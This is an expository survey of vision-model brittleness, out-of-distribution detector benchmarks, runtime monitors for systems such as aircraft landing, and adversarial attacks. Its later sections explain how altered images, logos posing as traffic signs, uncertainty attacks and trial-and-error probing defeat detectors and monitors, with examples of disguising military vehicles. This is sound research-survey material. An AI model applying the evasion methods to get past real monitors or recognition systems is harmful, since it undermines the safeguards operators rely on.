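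A model can recognise a rotated object without judging its orientation well. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found that 12 vision-language models could tell whether an object had turned between two pictures with an average accuracy of 87.8 percent. When asked to estimate roughly how far it had turned, they averaged 40.5 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing and 88.9 percent for people. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well encoders could pick out the parts of a scene from new angles. DINOv3 still performed well at extreme viewpoints, while SigLIP 2 got much worse, although the two score about the same on ObjectNet.

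### The view from above

Even a familiar vehicle is in an unusual pose when seen from directly overhead, and it may cover only a few dozen pixels. Increasing model size seems to help less on satellite scenes. In the last column of the table above, the largest Perception Encoder scores only 3 points higher than the smallest, despite having about twenty times as many parameters.

In *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner (2026) tested eight models built for overhead imagery on 11 tasks, pairing familiar data with data that differed in ways such as place, time, scale or sensor. The models did around 20 percent worse on the unfamiliar data, whatever their size, design or training, and general-purpose vision models were about equally robust. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks cannot be used to determine which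 change causes such losses. A new region may differ in its buildings, vegetation and light at once.

Damage to the image itself also reduces accuracy. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applied 12 kinds of damage, including haze, blur, sensor noise and rotation, to high-resolution overhead images. The best scene classifier's accuracy fell from 97.4 percent on clean images to an average of 91.8 percent on damaged ones. Object detectors typically lost more than 5 points of mean average precision.

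Identifying the type of an object is harder than finding it. *AI Can Count Aircraft from Space. Understanding Them Requires a World Model* (2026), by Frank Tanner of the data company Innodata, reports a test of nine general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 on 300 satellite images of aircraft. The best model counted the aircraft correctly almost 88 percent of the time but reached only about 55 percent when classifying them into seven types. Most of the others got 25 to 33 percent on classification. Tanner attributes the weak classification results to the lack of an internal model of the physical world, but they are partly explained by the fact that some types differ mainly in size and the models had no information about the scale of the image.

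The same distinction may explain why experts disagree about how mature the technology is. In *Sensing the Threat* (2026), Shelby Pierson, a former head of analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, calls computer vision for overhead imagery mature and blames institutions for its slow adoption. But Pierson warns that targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, and that models trained on a fixed dataset can quickly become obsolete as adversaries modify their equipment.

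### Lohn's two doubts about brittleness

People often call neural networks brittle, meaning that they work well within certain bounds but break down outside them. Lohn (2020) argues in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that both parts of this description are uncertain.

Even on familiar images, classifiers fall far short of the failure rates that safety standards in critical industries allow. In aviation, these range from about one failure in a thousand hours for the least critical systems to one in a billion hours for the most critical. A system that classifies ten images a second handles 36 million in a thousand hours, so meeting even the least strict standard would require an accuracy of 99.999997 percent. The best ImageNet classifiers in 2020 had accuracies in the upper 80s. Kisel and colleagues report 90 percent for the best classifier on corrected labels, which barely narrows the gap.

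This comparison is harsh because it counts every wrong label as a system failure. A real system sees the same object in many frames and may have other sensors. Lohn accepts that a system can be more reliable than its parts if those parts fail independently. Random noise may spoil one frame and leave the next intact, but a truck's paint appears in every frame, so extra frames protect much less against disguise.

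The second doubt is about how well networks perform on unfamiliar images. Lohn degraded 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and covering part of the image, each at ten strengths, and tested five standard networks on them. Accuracy mostly fell gradually, and the networks differed in which kinds of damage they handled best. Lohn concludes that the decline is not starkly different from that of people, but did not test people on these images, so this part of the argument is weaker.

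A gradual decline in average accuracy can also hide abrupt failures on individual images. If a model starts to mislabel each of ten photographs at a different strength of blur, average accuracy falls in ten small steps, even though each label changes suddenly. The average curve does not show the strength of blur at which a particular truck's label changes, which matters to someone who wants that truck to go unrecognised.

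Lohn's argument implies that a tester needs to estimate, before deployment, how often the system will encounter images at each degree of unfamiliarity and how often it will fail at each degree. Suppose that 95 percent of images are familiar and have an error rate of 1 percent, 4 percent are somewhat unfamiliar with an error rate of 10 percent, and 1 percent are very unfamiliar with an error rate of 50 percent. The overall error rate is then 0.95 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.85 percent. Lohn suggests setting a required level of performance for each degree, from familiar to very far from the training data. Flagging unfamiliar images can replace estimating the failure rates only where the system has a safe alternative to answering, such as handing control to a person.

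Verifying a very low failure rate also requires a very large number of test images. If a system fails on a share p of images, the chance that it passes all n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent when n is about 3/p. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in 36 million, a tester would need about 108 million correctly labelled images without a single failure.

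### What an average leaves out

These estimates hold only if no opponent chooses the images. In the example above, an opponent who can make every truck very unfamiliar raises the error rate for trucks from 1.85 to 50 percent without changing the model.

Published averages can hide weak spots of this kind. The overhead scene classifier that averaged 91.8 percent on damaged images got only 71.0 percent right under motion blur. Another model in the same test averaged 74.1 percent over all 12 kinds of damage, but fell from 90.9 percent on clean images to 32.4 percent under motion blur. The motion-blur figures are also averages, taken over many images and five strengths of blur, so accuracy on the worst combination of image and blur strength must be lower.

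Neither attackers nor defenders can reliably tell by eye which images a model will get wrong. Li, Klein and colleagues compared the mistakes of people and models on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means exactly the same mistakes. The scores ranged from 0 to 0.4, even though the best models were about as accurate as people. A model may therefore misidentify an image that people find easy, or correctly identify one that they find baffling.

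## Benchmark tests of methods that flag unfamiliar inputs

People cannot reliably pick out the images a model will get wrong, so developers have tried to flag them automatically with out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors. The better detectors work well when an image shows something plainly different from the training images, but much less well when it shows something new that resembles them. When unfamiliar images are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it scores well on benchmarks.

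### How the main detectors work

The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence, the highest softmax probability:

MSP(x) = max(p₁, …, pₖ)

The maximum softmax probability detector flags an image if the classifier's highest class probability is too low. The classifier already computes these probabilities, so the detector adds almost no computation, and researchers use it as the baseline for other methods. Its weakness is that softmax discards the overall level of the classifier's scores.

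The energy of an image retains the level:

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

Here log is the natural logarithm, and the detector flags images whose energy is too high. Suppose one image gets scores of 10, 5 and 5, and another gets 5, 0 and 0. The differences between the scores are the same for both images, so the top probability is 0.987 in each case. The energies are about −10.01 and −5.01, so a threshold of −8 would accept the first image and flag the second. Using energy helps if familiar images tend to produce higher scores than unfamiliar ones, but it fails on the extreme inputs that Hein and colleagues studied. In the earlier example with scores of 2x and x, the energy falls from about −2.3 at x = 1 to −20 at x = 10, so the input far outside the training range looks more familiar.

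Other detectors use the network's internal numbers. Just before it computes the scores, a network has reduced the image to a list of numbers called a feature vector, h. Images of the same kind tend to have similar feature vectors, so a detector can measure how far a new one lies from those of the training images. One such measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = min over labels c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

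The vector μ_c is the average feature vector of the training images with label c, and the matrix Σ records how much each feature varies around these averages and how the features vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to differences in features that vary a lot. Suppose two features vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1. A difference of 5 from the average adds 25/100 = 0.25 to the squared distance in the first feature and 25 in the second. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* that the method assumes every class forms a bell-shaped cloud with a similar spread, which may not be true of a deep network's features.

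A nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from the new vector, u, to the m-th closest vector from the training images:

D(x) = ‖u − u₍ₘ₎‖

Using, say, the fiftieth-nearest neighbour instead of the first prevents a single odd training image from making everything around it look familiar. But the system must store the training vectors and search them for each new image, which causes a delay that Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) consider significant in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their alternative measures how much a new image would add to the diversity of the training images, and it performs about as well with 1 percent of the training data as with all of it.

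Virtual-logit matching combines features with scores ("logit" is another name for a raw score). The feature vectors of training images vary mainly along a limited number of directions. The method takes the part of h that lies outside those directions, measures its length r, and multiplies it by a constant α, which brings it to the typical size of a top score. It then treats the result as the score of an extra label meaning "none of these":

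V(x) = exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

With scores of 5, 0 and 0, the extra label gets a probability of 0.02 if αr is 1 and 0.73 if αr is 6.

The last family changes the training. In outlier exposure, developers train the classifier on sample outliers as well as on labelled images, and minimise

L = (average of −log p_y over familiar images) + λ × (average of −(log p₁ + … + log pₖ)/k over outliers)

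where p_y is the probability of the correct label and λ sets the weight of the second part. That part is smallest when the classifier divides its confidence evenly. With three labels, an even split gives 1.10, while a split of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 gives 3.08. Hein and colleagues used the same idea with noise as the outliers.

### Two measures and the effect of rarity

Researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose four familiar images score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 3.5 and 5. The unfamiliar image scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

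AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, but an operator has to choose one. The second common measure, FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95 percent true positive rate), uses a single threshold, but researchers define it in two opposite ways. Some set the threshold to catch 95 percent of unfamiliar images and report the share of familiar images that the detector flags. Others set it to accept 95 percent of familiar images and report the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts. Lower is better under both definitions, but results from one can't be compared with results from the other.

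Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar images are, but the share of alarms that are correct does. Suppose a camera records 100,000 frames, 100 of them unfamiliar, and a detector catches 70 of these but wrongly flags 5 percent of the familiar frames. It would raise 5,065 alarms, of which 4,995 would be false and only 1.4 percent correct. Checking them all at a minute each would take 84 hours. If 10,000 of the frames were unfamiliar, the same detector would raise 7,000 correct alarms and 4,500 false ones, so 61 percent would be correct. For even half of the alarms to be correct in the first case, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.07 percent while still catching the same 70 frames.

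The calculation is a little too pessimistic for video, because neighbouring frames look alike and a reviewer can often dismiss a run of false alarms at a glance. But benchmarks are too optimistic by a much larger margin. The ImageNet test in the best-known detector benchmark has 45,000 familiar images and about 55,000 unfamiliar ones in its harder group alone.

### No detector wins everywhere

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 40 methods under common rules. It tested classifiers trained on collections such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against "near" sets of unfamiliar images, which are hard to tell from familiar ones, and "far" sets, which are easier. Common rules were needed because some earlier researchers had tuned their detectors on the test images. In the first version of the benchmark, some categories of outlier images used in training also appeared in the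 test, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for the six methods above and for ASH, which removes some of the network's internal activity and rescales the rest before computing the energy.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
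| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| Virtual-logit matching | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | not tested | not tested |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH is the worst of the seven methods on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. On the near ImageNet sets, energy does no better than plain confidence, despite its advantage in the worked example, and Mahalanobis distance is barely better than guessing. Part of the gap between the near and far ImageNet sets exists because Zhang and colleagues sorted them by how difficult they were for detectors.

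Outlier exposure scored highest on CIFAR-10, but its advantage mostly disappeared on a 200-category version of ImageNet. There it scored 84.8 on the near sets and 89.0 on the far ones, while plain confidence scored 83.3 and 90.1. The researchers did not test it on full ImageNet, partly because training outliers that do not overlap with the test images are hard to find.

These tests count only new kinds of object as unfamiliar, so they don't include known objects that look unusual, such as a truck painted with stripes. Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" version, which includes blurred or restyled pictures of known objects and treats them as familiar, so the detector should not flag them. All the methods they tried had significant trouble with this version. By this standard, flagging the striped truck is a mistake, though the alarm might help an operator if the classifier was about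 to mislabel the truck.

A detector's ranking also depends on how developers trained the classifier. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet in a different way, using eight sets of unfamiliar images. The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for 34 percent of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of detector and training method accounted for another 21 percent, far more than either did alone. ASH and several other leading detectors performed best, or nearly so, on the version trained in the standard way, which researchers also usually use to develop detectors.

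Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers made detection easier only up to the accuracy of the standard version, about 76 percent. Many researchers had assumed that detection improves with accuracy. Above 76 percent, the correlation between the two was −0.08, which is so weak that it is safer to say accuracy stopped helping than that it made detection worse. An operator who retrains a classifier, for instance to recognise trucks in new paint, should therefore retest the detector.

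### Unfamiliar images that detectors miss

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) presents a much harder test built from mislabelled ImageNet photographs. A project to relabel ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs had left 2,597 without a label. Among these, annotators found 655 that clearly showed something outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled in ImageNet as an electric ray.

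The researchers set each detector's threshold to accept 95 percent of familiar images. With the most accurate classifier they tested, the best of 21 detectors accepted 65.0 percent of the 655 new photographs. The best detector accepted 16.9 percent of the images in NINCO, an earlier set that researchers had also checked by hand, and only 1.2 percent of those in a popular set of plant pictures. The best AUROC on the new photographs was 84.2 percent, and a reader who saw only that score would probably not guess that the detectors missed most of them. Mahalanobis distance, which did poorly in the 2023 comparison, was among the best methods in this test, in a newer version that first scales the feature vectors to the same length.

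The set is small, but the sampling error is under 4 points, far too little to explain the gap. The choice of images explains more of it. People had already mistaken each photograph for one of ImageNet's categories when they assembled the collection, so the test measures how well detectors flag close lookalikes, but not how often a camera would encounter one.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested zero-shot vision-language models. Such a model can flag an image that too closely matches a second list of names, for things not on the system's own list. With the best model, a second list drawn from a general dictionary left 68.9 percent of the photographs undetected. A list of close relatives of each category, written by a language model, left 51.3 percent undetected, and the correct names of the unfamiliar objects left only 6.0 percent. The model could therefore distinguish the objects when given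 the correct names. This helps a defender who can guess what will appear, but it offers little against a disguised truck, because the truck's correct name is already on the system's own list.

Changes of appearance are closer to the problem of disguise. Anthony and colleagues studied them in the skin-lesion work described earlier, where many detectors caught red ink more easily than black. Red and black marks might have differed in other ways, so the researchers recoloured calibration charts in the photographs, turning reddish ones black and the others the colour of a lesion. Detection still depended on colour. In a second experiment, they trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart is bright, and added small squares of varying brightness. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, but when the researchers darkened the hearts and retrained the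 networks, dark squares became easier to detect.

On the skin photographs, detectors that use the network's deeper features lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC when the mark did not resemble a lesion, compared with 1.5 points for those based mainly on confidence. A possible reason is that Mahalanobis distance divides colour differences by their variance in the training images, so if colour varies a lot there, even a striking change of colour adds little to the distance. Anthony and colleagues found that the directions most sensitive to colour tended to have high variance, and that removing a few of them narrowed the gap for several detectors. Varying the colours during training did not reliably help.

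Despite their smaller loss, no confidence-based detector reached 77 percent on the colour charts, while the best feature-based detector scored above 95 percent even for dissimilar colours. Colour mattered only when the charts were fairly small, since those covering more than a tenth of the picture were easy to detect in any colour. Paint that covers a whole vehicle may be more like those large charts, but the study did not test vehicles.

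### Unknown objects in street scenes

Unknown objects are harder to flag with an object detector than with a classifier, because the detector may draw no box around them. Training teaches it to treat everything outside the classes it was trained on as background. Most methods for flagging unknown objects score only the boxes the detector has drawn, so they cannot flag an object that has no box. AUROC and FPR95 also do not apply, because they need separate sets of familiar and unfamiliar images, and one street scene can contain both kinds of object.

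In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) counted how many unknown objects each method located. They used an image generator to paint unusual objects, such as penguins, into street photographs, and trained an object detector to find them as one extra category. On a test with 557 real obstacles on roads, their detector found 474 and raised 471 false alarms. An ordinary object detector found 142, counting a hit whatever label it assigned. An earlier method, which creates artificial outliers among the feature vectors and trains the system to score its boxes, found 16.

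The new detector's results were less impressive on other tests. On a larger test of objects left on roads, it found 1,245 of 1,928 objects and raised 2,565 false alarms, so about two in three alarms were wrong. On pictures collected from the web, it found 419 of 731 objects, slightly fewer than the ordinary detector's 445, but raised only 1,222 false alarms compared with 6,772.

The painted objects came from a list of 90 kinds, 20 of which also appeared in the tests. Removing those 20 from training lowered average precision by at most 1.5 points for one version of the detector. Another version lost 3.6 points on one test, but it lost 4.1 when 20 unrelated kinds were removed instead, so the method seems to learn something more general than the objects on its list. It still learns about new kinds of object, though, and none of these tests measured whether it would flag a known vehicle that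 paint had caused the detector to treat as background.

### Whether a monitor should flag unfamiliarity or error

All these benchmarks reward a detector for recognising unfamiliar images. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is the wrong target for a runtime monitor, the component that decides whether a system may act on a model's answer. The paper argues that the monitor should reject wrong answers and accept right ones, whether or not the image is familiar. It calls the set of inputs that a model gets right the model's scope.

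They argue in part that unfamiliarity has no clear boundary. When they brightened a set of test photographs in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent to 80.4, then 55.2, then 37.9. The data don't determine at which step the pictures became unfamiliar, but anyone with the correct labels can check whether an answer is wrong.

They also argue that a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would still be a poor monitor, because models make mistakes on familiar images and get many unfamiliar ones right. To test this, they simulated such a detector for two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector typically still let through more than 7 percent of the classifier's errors. It did worse when the images showed known objects under changed conditions or had been altered by an attacker, and in those cases it also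 rejected many correct answers.

The 7 percent depends on the mix of images and would be much larger in most real uses. Suppose again that 100 of 100,000 frames are unfamiliar and that the classifier misclassifies all of those and 1 percent of the rest. It makes 1,099 errors, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar frames catches only 100 of them, or 9 percent.

Krumpl and colleagues provide independent evidence that detecting unfamiliar images is a different task from detecting wrong answers. They first measured how well detectors separated right answers from wrong ones on familiar images alone. Plain confidence had an AUROC of 84.8 percent, nearest neighbours 63.2, and GRAM, which checks statistics from many of the network's layers, 50.0, the same as guessing. The order reversed when the detectors had to separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier had got wrong. Confidence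 scored 67.7, nearest neighbours 84.0 and GRAM 89.7. Krumpl and colleagues consider it an advantage that GRAM ignores whether the classifier is right. The same property would make GRAM useless as a monitor on familiar images by the standard of Guérin and colleagues.

Guérin and colleagues are right about systems that must act on each answer, and later work such as *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), on how to set a monitor's threshold, adopts their target of catching errors. But this target does not remove the ambiguity they complain about. A monitor's measured success depends on which images the test contains, and they recommend including unfamiliar ones, so someone still has to decide which unfamiliar images to use. A warning that an image is unfamiliar can also be useful when the system's answer is right. For example, an army would want to know that its opponent has started painting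 trucks in stripes, even if the army's software still recognises them.

A third possible approach is to check whether the model has a sound basis for its answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction when the model's internal representation lacks the features it normally relies on, even if the image looks valid and the model's confidence is high.

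### Monitors for landing an aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of monitor on a small object detector that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the limits the system was designed for. The second compared four properties of the picture, such as brightness and the number of edges, with their ranges in the training images. The third recorded the range of the network's internal values when its output was correct, and rejected any later output for which the values fell outside that range.

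The system made an error on about one in five of the 2,212 test images of runways it had not seen before. The table shows each monitor's results per 1,000 images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| Operating limits | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Picture properties | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Internal numbers | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

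Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors complement one another, since together they catch nearly as many errors as their separate totals added up. However, the three together caught 48 percent of the errors while rejecting 41 percent of all images, and rejecting that many images at random would have caught about 41 percent of the errors. The first two monitors were also close to chance when used alone, but the third did better, catching 20 percent of the errors while rejecting 11 percent of the images. The first monitor is meant to enforce the design limits, though, and the system can still be right outside them.

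The researchers then degraded the pictures with noise, blur, fog and excess brightness. Under the mildest noise, the system made errors on 319 of 1,000 images. The monitor of picture properties caught all of these errors, but only by rejecting 998 of the images. The monitor of internal numbers caught only 39 of them. The monitor of picture properties was not dependable even as a rough warning, since it caught just 60 of 386 errors under a moderate frosted blur.

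Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for degraded pictures because they are rare, but conclude that their monitors still reject too many good outputs for safety-critical use. Rarity justifies the high rate when weather or faulty cameras degrade the pictures, but not when an attacker does it on purpose, because the attacker could then make the monitor shut the system down at any time.

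### An opponent who reacts to the detector

In these benchmarks, the researchers choose the unfamiliar images before the test and do not change them in response to the detector. Even the hostile images used by Guérin and colleagues came from standard attacks on the classifier that were not designed to evade the monitor, so the results do not show whether the monitor would catch an attacker who tried to evade it. Other work tests adaptive attacks in digital experiments or trains detectors to withstand them.

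An opponent can also adapt by trial and error. Suppose a detector catches 70 percent of unfamiliar designs and an opponent tries five, chosen independently. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. If the opponent can tell which design worked and reproduce it reliably, the detector's success rate against that opponent drops from 70 percent to nearly zero, although its benchmark score has not changed. This can happen quickly on a website, where anyone who uploads a picture learns at once whether the site accepted it.

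## Digital experiments with hostile inputs

A detector that catches most unfamiliar images on a benchmark can miss nearly all of them once someone alters their pixels to deceive it. In most experiments that show this, each pixel may change only by a limited amount. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, and a common limit is 8 levels, about 3 percent of the range, so the picture looks much the same to a person.

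### Starting from an unfamiliar image

Earlier experimenters mostly altered images from the test set, for example by changing a picture of a truck until a network labelled it a ship. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, started from images that fitted none of the network's labels and altered them to make the network assign a randomly chosen label. They used 11 networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and took unfamiliar images from five sources for each, ranging from web photographs to random noise.

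The researchers first attacked ODIN, a detector that refines the simple confidence threshold. It accepted 95 percent of familiar images and caught more than 78 percent of the unaltered images from each unfamiliar source. When the researchers could change each pixel by up to 16 levels, ODIN missed between 97.4 and 99.8 percent of the images from four of the five sources. It missed only 4.2 percent of the altered images from the fifth source, random noise, but nearly all of them when it was used with a different network.

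ODIN fails this way because it treats high confidence as a sign of familiarity. An attacker who makes a network give a chosen label with high confidence therefore gets past the detector without extra effort.

A second detector did better, missing at most 47.5 percent of the altered images. Its designers had trained the classifier to spread its confidence evenly across classes when shown artificial outliers. Even when the researchers removed the limit on changes to the images, the miss rate did not approach 100 percent. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that their attack got too little information from this network about which changes would help. If so, a better attack might fool the detector more than 47.5 percent of the time.

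The researchers also tested networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which developers train a network on altered images with the correct labels. Against one such CIFAR-10 network, attacks that started from ordinary test images got the chosen label 22.9 percent of the time. The rate rose to 44.9 percent for attacks that started from ImageNet photographs and 87.9 percent for those that started from noise. The training had protected the network much better near familiar images than elsewhere. The noise result is probably the least relevant to a camera, which rarely records anything like it. Attacks seldom succeeded when they aimed for the label that the network considered least likely, working 5.1 percent of the time from test images and 7.1 percent from noise.

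The same thing happened to a digit-reading network trained to support certificates. The attack's success rate rose from 0.6 percent with familiar digits to 72.1 percent with ImageNet photographs. This is consistent with the certificates, which cover only small changes to a particular image.

Adding just 5,000 altered ImageNet pictures to the training data, under an extra label for "none of these", cut the success rate of attacks using ImageNet photographs from 44.9 to 7.4 percent. Training on a different photograph collection cut it to 15.8 percent, so some of the protection carried over to images from other sources. Sehwag and colleagues consider protection against every kind of unfamiliar image the main unsolved problem.

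### Logos that pass for traffic signs

A car passes far more shop signs than traffic signs, and its sign recogniser has to ignore them. It normally can, because it labels most of them with low confidence or changes their label as the car moves. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) tested whether an attacker could remove both clues. They made 20 altered versions of each of seven well-known logos, each meant to pass for a particular traffic sign. Their network, which was 98.5 percent accurate on real signs, gave 85.71 percent of the altered logos the intended label, with an average confidence of 97.5 percent.

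The researchers then digitally varied the brightness, angle and size of the images to imitate what a moving camera would see. The success rate fell to 65.07 percent, still high enough to defeat a rule that ignores objects with inconsistent labels.

Adversarial training reduced the attack success rate from 85.71 to 11.42 percent for logos and from 54.34 to 2.53 percent for altered pictures of real traffic signs. As in the 2019 study, the defence worked less well on objects from outside the training distribution, but this difference was much smaller than the reduction for either kind of image.

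### Detectors before and after an attack

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested a wider range of detectors, including several other researchers had built to withstand attacks. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones from eight other collections. The attacks targeted the detector's score and could change each pixel by up to 8 levels. The table gives the AUROC in percent, where random guessing scores 50.

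| Detector | No attack | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 97.5 | 44.8 | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| OpenGAN, trained with artificial outliers | 97.1 | 47.3 | 42.5 | 26.6 |
| ALOE, trained on altered images of both kinds | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| ATD, the researchers' own | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

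The first two detectors used a vision transformer, a more powerful network than most in these studies, and had the two best scores in the table before the attack. An AUROC of 0 means that practically every altered familiar image got a higher unfamiliarity score than every altered unfamiliar one. Reversing the detector's answers would not fix this, because the detector would then be wrong about unaltered images.

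The two middle columns show attacks with different aims. Altering familiar images causes false alarms, while altering unfamiliar images lets them pass as familiar. Mahalanobis distance was more vulnerable to the first attack and softmax probability to the second, so an operator choosing between them would need to know the attacker's aim. In the last column, the attacker controls every image the system receives, which would be rare in practice. Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that this also allows the attacker twice as much alteration.

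ATD combines adversarial training with artificial outliers. It lost 25 points when the researchers altered both kinds of image. They attacked it for longer than they attacked the other detectors, so the comparison does not seem to favour it. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar collection, it fell from 87.7 to 55.3, barely better than guessing. Researchers are still looking for better detectors, and *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) is a recent proposal.

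### Hiding doubt and creating it

An attacker can also change how confident a model appears without changing its labels. Suppose a system examines 1,000 images and withholds its answer on the 100 it is least sure of. It answers the other 900, with 882 right and 18 wrong. Its withheld answers would have been right on 40 images and wrong on 60.

If an opponent hides the uncertainty about the withheld images, the system answers all 1,000 and its errors rise from 18 to 78. If an opponent instead creates uncertainty about 400 of the correct answers, the system gives only 500 answers, of which 482 are right. The share of its answers that are right falls only from 98 to 96.4 percent, but someone else must handle the other half of the images. Creating doubt therefore threatens availability more than accuracy. In both cases the system's labels are still right for 922 of the 1,000 images, so an operator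 who monitored only label accuracy would not notice the change.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction but tests only attacks that hide doubt. The researchers attacked several ways of estimating uncertainty, including Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with different units switched off and measures how much the answers vary, and deep ensembles, which compare the answers of several separately trained networks. They mixed 600 familiar images with 900 unfamiliar ones and checked which the system rejected first. Without an attack, it mostly rejected the unfamiliar images first, as it should. Large enough changes to the unfamiliar images, still within 8 levels, made it start rejecting the familiar ones first.

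Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, altered images to lower an ImageNet classifier's confidence in its correct answers and raise its confidence in its wrong ones, without changing any predicted labels. The accuracy of one network, EfficientNet, stayed at 77.67 percent, but a user who accepted only the fifth of its answers with the highest confidence would have got almost only errors. Each pixel changed by at most 0.5 percent of the brightness range, little more than one level. The changes could be this small because the attack never had to change an image's predicted label.

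Networks designed to abstain on some images were also vulnerable. One of them, SelectiveNet, learns during training which images to classify and which to reject. Under attack, one version's error rate on the images it accepted rose from 0.67 percent to as much as 8.29 percent.

These results depend on the attacker knowing which answers are wrong, since that determines whether to raise or lower the confidence in each one. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that this could be hard to learn at scale. An opponent disguising its own trucks knows what they are, but would also need to know how the enemy's software labels them.

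The two studies reached different conclusions about which method is most robust. Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles were more resilient than single networks, and that resilience increased with ensemble size. Ledda and colleagues found that ensembles were the least robust of the methods they compared and Monte Carlo dropout the most. The studies used different images and attacks, and only one included attempts to create doubt, so neither ranking is a safe basis for choosing a method. Researchers have studied defences much less than attacks. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) identified only one earlier work that proposed a defence designed for such attacks.

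There is less evidence on creating doubt alone. The closest measurement is the column for altered familiar images in the table above, since an operator would have to review or discard whatever the detector flagged. Sehwag and colleagues altered 30 harmless images that a commercial content-moderation service had rated safe, and got the service to rate them as objectionable with an average confidence of 0.7. Although the service was wrong rather than unsure, a large number of such images would also waste its human moderators' time. The researchers did not know the service's internals, but they needed about 3,000 queries on average to succeed.

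### Why weak tests flattered defences

Many researchers hoped to detect altered images by the uncertainty they caused in a model. Two results from 2017 gave this some support. *How Wrong Am I?* found that the uncertainty estimates of Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model, generally reflected the alterations, although some models remained vulnerable. A detector based on Monte Carlo dropout caught 96 percent of altered CIFAR-10 images with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

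Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then tried an adaptive attack on that detector. According to Ledda and colleagues, the attack evaded it 98 percent of the time but required notably large changes to the images. The 96 percent figure was correct, but it came from attacks meant only to change the label, with no reason to keep the uncertainty low. A model that represents its own uncertainty also does not necessarily give better answers under attack. *Localized Uncertainty Attacks* (Dia, Karaletsos and colleagues, 2021) reports that a standard attack reduced the accuracy of one such classifier on CIFAR-10 from 89.62 percent to zero.

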